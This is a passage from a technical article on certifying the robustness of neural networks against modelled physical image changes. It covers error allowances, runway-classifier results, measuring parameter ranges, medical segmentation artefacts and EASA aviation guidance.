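The constant $L$ has to hold on the enlarged set because ReLUs that were off for every modelled image may switch on once the error is added. If an engineer calculated $L = 40$ for errors of up to 0.01, the certificate would cover errors only up to 0.01, even though $0.8/40$ is 0.02. A crude estimate of $L$, such as the product of each layer's largest possible amplification, is valid but can be far too high. If it gave 400 instead of 40, the tolerated error would shrink to about half a grey level.

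The other way is to give the verifier the enlarged set directly, with the errors $e_i$ as extra inputs. This can give a better bound because it doesn't treat the worst margin and the worst sensitivity as if they occurred at the same image. It also works for contrast, which Elboher and colleagues could not combine with noise in the original image. If the error comes after the contrast change, the contrast factor doesn't multiply it, so the formula stays linear.

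### What the allowance costs

Allowing for error in the domain model adds inputs, which removes much of the model's benefit. For a brightness shift of a 32 by 32 greyscale image, a separate error term for each pixel raises the number of inputs from 1 to 1,025.

The allowance also shares a drawback with the 0.01 tolerance in the homography bounds. If the modelled set includes the original image, as it usually does, no verifier can certify a network that fails under arbitrary noise of size $\eta$, however realistic the domain model is. The Airbus runway classifier shows how severe this limit can be, because Elboher and colleagues verified brightness changes and pixel noise in the same query. The table gives the number of images certified out of 1,097.

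| Brightness change up to | No noise | Noise up to 0.05 | Noise up to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,097 | 235 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 1,073 | 194 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 988 | 69 | 6 |

Allowing for noise of 0.05, or 13 grey levels, reduces the certified share for small brightness changes from 98% to 18%. About half of the images at that setting were undecided, so a better verifier might certify some of them. But 325 images have counterexamples under noise of 0.05 alone, so they can't be certified at that noise level under any brightness model. For brightness changes of up to 0.1, the average time per proof also rose, from 80 seconds without noise to 424 seconds with noise of 0.05 and 2,027 seconds with noise of 0.10. The experiment didn't include smaller noise levels, so the effect of allowing for noise of 0.02 is unknown.

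The domain model can still tighten the bound after allowing for its error. In the earlier two-pixel example, the output $x_1 - x_2$ was 0.1 for every brightness shift. Its sensitivity constant is 2, since raising one pixel and lowering the other by $\delta$ changes the output by $2\delta$. With an error allowance of 0.04, the output is still at least $0.1 - 2(0.04) = 0.02$, however large the shift. A ball that covered a shift of 0.1 plus the same error would need a radius of 0.14, and the proof would fail.

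Whether an allowance of 0.02 is enough depends on the kind of error. If fog hides 30% of a sign 20 metres away, it hides 30.25% of a part of the sign 20 cm further back. The uniform formula is then wrong by at most 0.0025, well within the allowance. For a dark building 100 metres away in the same fog, the formula is wrong by about 0.4, which is too large for any useful allowance to cover.

Errors in geometry use up the allowance much faster. Where neighbouring pixels differ by 0.8, moving the edge by 0.025 of a pixel changes the brightness by 0.02. With a focal length of 50 pixels, turning the camera by about 0.03 degrees is enough to cause that shift. The error from assuming a flat scene can still stay within the allowance if the surface is only slightly bent. If a camera 5 metres from a sign moves 10 cm sideways, a part of the sign that is bent 5 cm towards the camera shifts by an extra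 0.01 of a pixel, which changes the brightness by 0.008. A part bent by 30 cm changes it by 0.05, which exceeds the allowance.

A geometric error is often better treated as another parameter than as an allowance on each pixel. If the focal length is uncertain by 1%, content at the edge of a 32-pixel image moves by 0.16 of a pixel, and the value of a pixel on a black-and-white edge there can change by 0.13. Allowing each pixel to vary by that much would make most proofs fail. Making the focal length a parameter adds only one input and keeps the pixels coupled.

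### Several changes at once

The runway results also include a test of effects that occur together. Of the 1,097 images, 235 are certified for noise of up to 0.05 and 988 for brightness changes of up to 0.4, so at least 126 must be certified for each change separately. Only 69 are certified for the two combined, which leaves at least 57 that are certified for each change separately but not for the combination. With brightness changes of up to 0.1, the same calculation gives at least 17 such images.

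Some of these 57 images may be robust even though the verifier couldn't decide them. They still prove that separate certificates can't simply be added together.

One cell of the published results is wrong. For noise of 0.05 and brightness changes of up to 0.5, Elboher and colleagues list 1,093 counterexamples and 52 proofs, a total of 1,145 results for only 1,097 images. The number of counterexamples falls to 936 when the noise doubles, although every counterexample at the lower noise level is also one at the higher level. The figures used above don't have this problem.

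Most studies in the earlier sections vary one thing at a time. Durand and colleagues, for example, verified their six camera movements separately. But a braking car pitches forward while it moves, and a bend in the road adds roll and yaw. Covering all six movements together requires bounding each pixel over a six-dimensional box. Cutting each range into ten parts, which worked well for a single rotation, would produce a million boxes.

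The domain model may also apply effects in the wrong order. A moving camera blurs the scene, but not the noise its electronics add afterwards. A model that adds the noise before the blur would smooth the noise away, so the certificate would cover images that are cleaner than those the camera produces.

### Measuring the parameter range

Many of the ranges in the earlier sections use round numbers, such as 5 degrees of yaw or a brightness change of 0.1. Measurements from a real device would give ranges that apply to that device.

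Hospital staff can estimate an MRI scanner's bias field by scanning a phantom, a test object of known composition. If the phantom is uniform, any smooth variation in the image comes from the scanner, and fitting the bias-field polynomial to that variation gives one set of coefficients. Repeating this over several months and on several scanners gives a range for each coefficient. These ranges don't include the effect of a patient's body, which also changes the field. Two scans of the same person in quick succession would include that effect, but any movement between the scans would look like an error in the model.

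Engineers can photograph a calibration board, a printed pattern of known size, and calculate the camera's angle from the picture. Repeating this on many vehicles, both new and after months of use, gives a range for the mounting error. Motion sensor logs can add the pitch and roll that occur while driving.

Suppose the measurements are independent and come from the same conditions as future use. For one parameter, 473 measurements are enough to say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of future values will fall between the smallest and largest measured values. A box has two limits for each parameter, so more parameters require more data. For the 16 coefficients of a multiplicative bias field, the same guarantee requires about 4,200 scans.

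Independent samples are difficult to get. An hour of driving at 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 pictures, but they all share the same mounting error. The sample size for estimating this error is therefore the number of vehicles or installations.

The images in the runway study come from an Airbus project that recorded video on 400 flights over two years. Elboher and colleagues don't relate the brightness changes they tested to these recordings. If the flights were a representative sample and someone measured the largest brightness change in each, then with 95% confidence at most 0.75% of later flights would exceed the largest of the 400 values. At an airport with 1,000 flights a day, the certificate's condition could still fail on about seven flights a day.

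The same recordings could supply $\eta$. For a pair of pictures of the same scene, one original $x_0$ and one altered $y$, the model error is

$$\eta(y) = \min_{k \in K}\; \max_i\; \bigl|\, y_i - G(x_0, k)_i \,\bigr|$$

This resembles the recall test for image generators, except that it uses the worst pixel instead of the total distance. That makes it sensitive to small lesions that a total would hide, but also to ordinary noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, the worst of the 262,144 pixels in a 512 by 512 scan will typically be off by about 4.7 grey levels, which is nearly all of the five-level allowance in the worked example.

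An exact proof thus becomes part of a statistical argument. If at most 1% of images fall outside the parameter range and at most 1% have a model error above $\eta$, the condition holds for at least 98% of images. If each estimate has 95% confidence, the combined confidence may be only 90%.

### Do the modelled artefacts harm segmentation?

Measuring an artefact's range accurately is of little use if the artefact is harmless. Two studies from 2026 tested which image artefacts harm segmentation networks most, but both simulated them.

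In *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep-learning segmentation model*, Schanne, Cuenot and colleagues (2026) examined a network that outlines head and neck tumours from a patient's CT scan and positron emission tomography (PET) scan, which shows where tissue takes up a radioactive sugar. They trained the network, a 3D U-Net, on 474 patients from nine centres and tested it on 50 others. They added six artefacts to the CT and PET scans separately, each at three levels of severity, which gave 36 altered versions per patient.

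Blur, ghosting (faint repeated copies of the anatomy) and motion reduced the median Dice score by less than 0.05. Bias fields and spike noise (stripes across the image) did the most harm. They affected lymph node tumours more than primary tumours and sometimes erased the outline completely.

Two radiation oncologists, with 12 and 17 years of experience, also rated the outlines on a five-point scale, where 3 or more counted as usable. For unaltered scans, 80% of the ratings for primary tumours and 73% for lymph nodes were 3 or more. For altered scans, the figures were 78% for primary tumours and 28% for lymph nodes.

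The fall for lymph nodes overstates the effect of a typical artefact, because Schanne and colleagues chose the altered cases to represent the worst artefacts. They describe the result as a lower bound. The altered group also had only 18 cases, and the 32 unaltered cases were apparently different patients, so some of the difference may come from the patients themselves.

*Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, by Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), tested how well models segment brain tumours in MRI images degraded in eight ways, each at five severities. All 60 heads came from a simulator. They trained a U-Net and a variant with attention gates, which suppress irrelevant features, and tested both on 400 slices from 10 of the heads. The variant's Dice score fell from 0.99 on clean images to 0.49 with Gaussian noise and 0.24 with a contrast shift, both at the middle severity.

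The table compares these results with the models available for verification. The brain figures are Dice scores at the middle severity for the network with attention gates.

| Artefact | Head and neck tumours | Simulated brain tumours | Model for a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias field | Among the most harmful | Not tested as a degradation | Polynomial, linear before clipping |
| Spike noise | Among the most harmful | Not tested | None in the studies above |
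| Gaussian noise | Not among the worst three | 0.49 | Separate range for each pixel |
| Contrast (gamma) | Not tested | 0.24 | One non-linear parameter |
| Blur | Median loss below 0.05 | 0.96 | One linear parameter |
| Motion | Median loss below 0.05 | 0.96 | Blur along a line |

Bias fields and contrast changes are both harmful and easy to model. Spike noise should also be possible to model, at least approximately, because a single spike in an MRI scanner's raw data adds one regular stripe pattern to the image. If the direction and spacing of the stripes are fixed, a star set needs only two weights to represent their strength and position. Each combination of direction and spacing would need its own query.

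The ranking of artefacts depends on how strong each one is, and neither study took its strengths from measured scans. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal describe their middle level as moderate clinical degradation, but they calibrated the scale on simulated heads. Under noise, the Dice score falls from 0.99 at the second level to 0.49 at the third. Their contrast shift uses a gamma of 0.8 at the mildest level and 0.22 at the most severe. The range of 0.8 to 1.25 in the earlier gamma example therefore reaches only the mildest level, and a certificate for that range would not cover the stronger shifts that made the network fail.

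*Testing the Trust* (Carannante, Bouaynaya and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that segmentation models perform similarly on clean or mildly degraded images, but that their performance diverges as the degradation grows. A comparison over a narrow parameter range could therefore miss the most important differences between models.

Some of the simulated artefacts also have the wrong physics. Bias fields from uneven coils belong to MRI, but Schanne and colleagues added them to CT and PET. Their result suggests that smooth brightness changes can harm such networks, but it doesn't show that CT scanners produce changes of that shape and size. Neither study tested beam hardening, the CT artefact in the kidney proofs. In the simulated MRI study, the degradation labelled as coil sensitivity adds the same value everywhere. The score of 0.99 under that degradation is therefore weak evidence about real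 bias fields, especially as the simulator had already added such fields to the training images.

Medians can also hide rare failures. Motion had a small median effect, but Schanne and colleagues included it among the three worst artefacts for the clinical ratings. Severe motion in PET sometimes created bright spots that looked like diseased lymph nodes. A certificate has an advantage over an average when rare cases matter, because it bounds the worst case in its range.

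A tighter bound still has to apply to the right quantity. The Dice score correlated only moderately with the oncologists' ratings, at 0.67 for primary tumours and 0.5 for lymph nodes. A missed lymph node is a serious error in radiotherapy, while a slightly rough outline may make no difference. The network also missed the lymph-node tumour completely in 5 of the 50 unaltered test cases. Proving that those outputs are stable would only show that the network keeps missing the tumour.

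A network's uncertainty could perhaps be used to warn users when an image falls outside the modelled set. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal ran their network 30 times on each slice, switching off random units each time, and measured the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. A failed slice had higher uncertainty than a successful one in 99% of comparisons for contrast shifts and 84% for Gaussian noise, where chance would give 50%. For missing patches the figure was only 29%, so failed slices tended to have lower uncertainty. Such a warning may help with changes to the whole image, but it can't replace checking the certificate's condition.

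### Attackers and physical limits

A physical model deliberately leaves out images that no device would record, which is a weakness if someone can edit the image afterwards. A certificate for bias fields gives no protection against an attacker who changes individual pixels in a hospital's image archive, even by one grey level. The L-infinity ball covers every such edit up to its radius, as well as small errors that nobody thought to model, such as those from file compression or a software fault.

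An attacker with access to the image file need not stay within the certified radius. Replacing the whole scan, or painting over a lesion that differs from its surroundings by 0.2, falls far outside a ball of radius 0.02. Digital signatures on image files address that threat more directly than a robustness proof. Many attackers can only change the scene, for example by turning a sign or shining a lamp at it, which can change thousands of pixels by large amounts. If the domain model includes the change, the certificate covers the attacker's best choice of angle or brightness as well as angles and brightnesses that occur by accident.

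Neither kind of certificate covers a sticker on a sign, because the sticker changes a few pixels by more than a small ball allows and in a pattern that no camera movement produces. The enlarged set contains any digital edit of up to $\eta$ on top of any modelled change, so it covers more than either set alone. It is the set to certify for a system that faces both digital edits and modelled changes, if the verifier can handle it.

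### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to define an operational design domain, the conditions under which a machine-learning component is meant to work. This domain would be the natural source for a parameter range. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), developers must also use it to guide how they select, collect and prepare their data.

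Operating conditions written for people must be converted before a verifier can use them. Suppose a system is approved for visibility of at least 800 metres. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance at which fog removes 95% of the contrast, so the haze density is at most 7% for a sign 20 metres away and 31% for a building at 100 metres. A density of 50% at 20 metres would mean visibility of less than 90 metres, which is so far outside the approved conditions that certifying it would be wasted effort.

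EASA is open to formal proofs. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, its joint report with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, finds that formal methods can help assess a model's stability and robustness for key certification objectives in the agency's guidance. The report recommends no particular method or tool. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework* adds that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet the objectives for concepts such as the design domain. A developer can therefore offer a formal bound as evidence, but cannot be sure that EASA will accept a given domain model or $\eta$.

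EASA is still developing binding rules for AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, closed public comments in March and not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA has extended its draft guidance to "advanced automation", in which the user may not be present during operation.

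A 2024 NASA research report lists formal methods among the ways to specify, analyse and check the properties of machine-learning components, but it is not a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule. Durand and colleagues say they chose a low-criticality task for their runway classifier because of recommendations from the FAA and EASA.

EASA's openness to formal methods doesn't extend to other industries. Carmakers use a separate AI safety specification, ISO/PAS 8800, and the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices in the United States. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU AI Act's full requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to medical devices, while those for cars and aircraft come mostly through the laws of their own sectors. The obligations for AI safety components in these products start on 2 August 2028.
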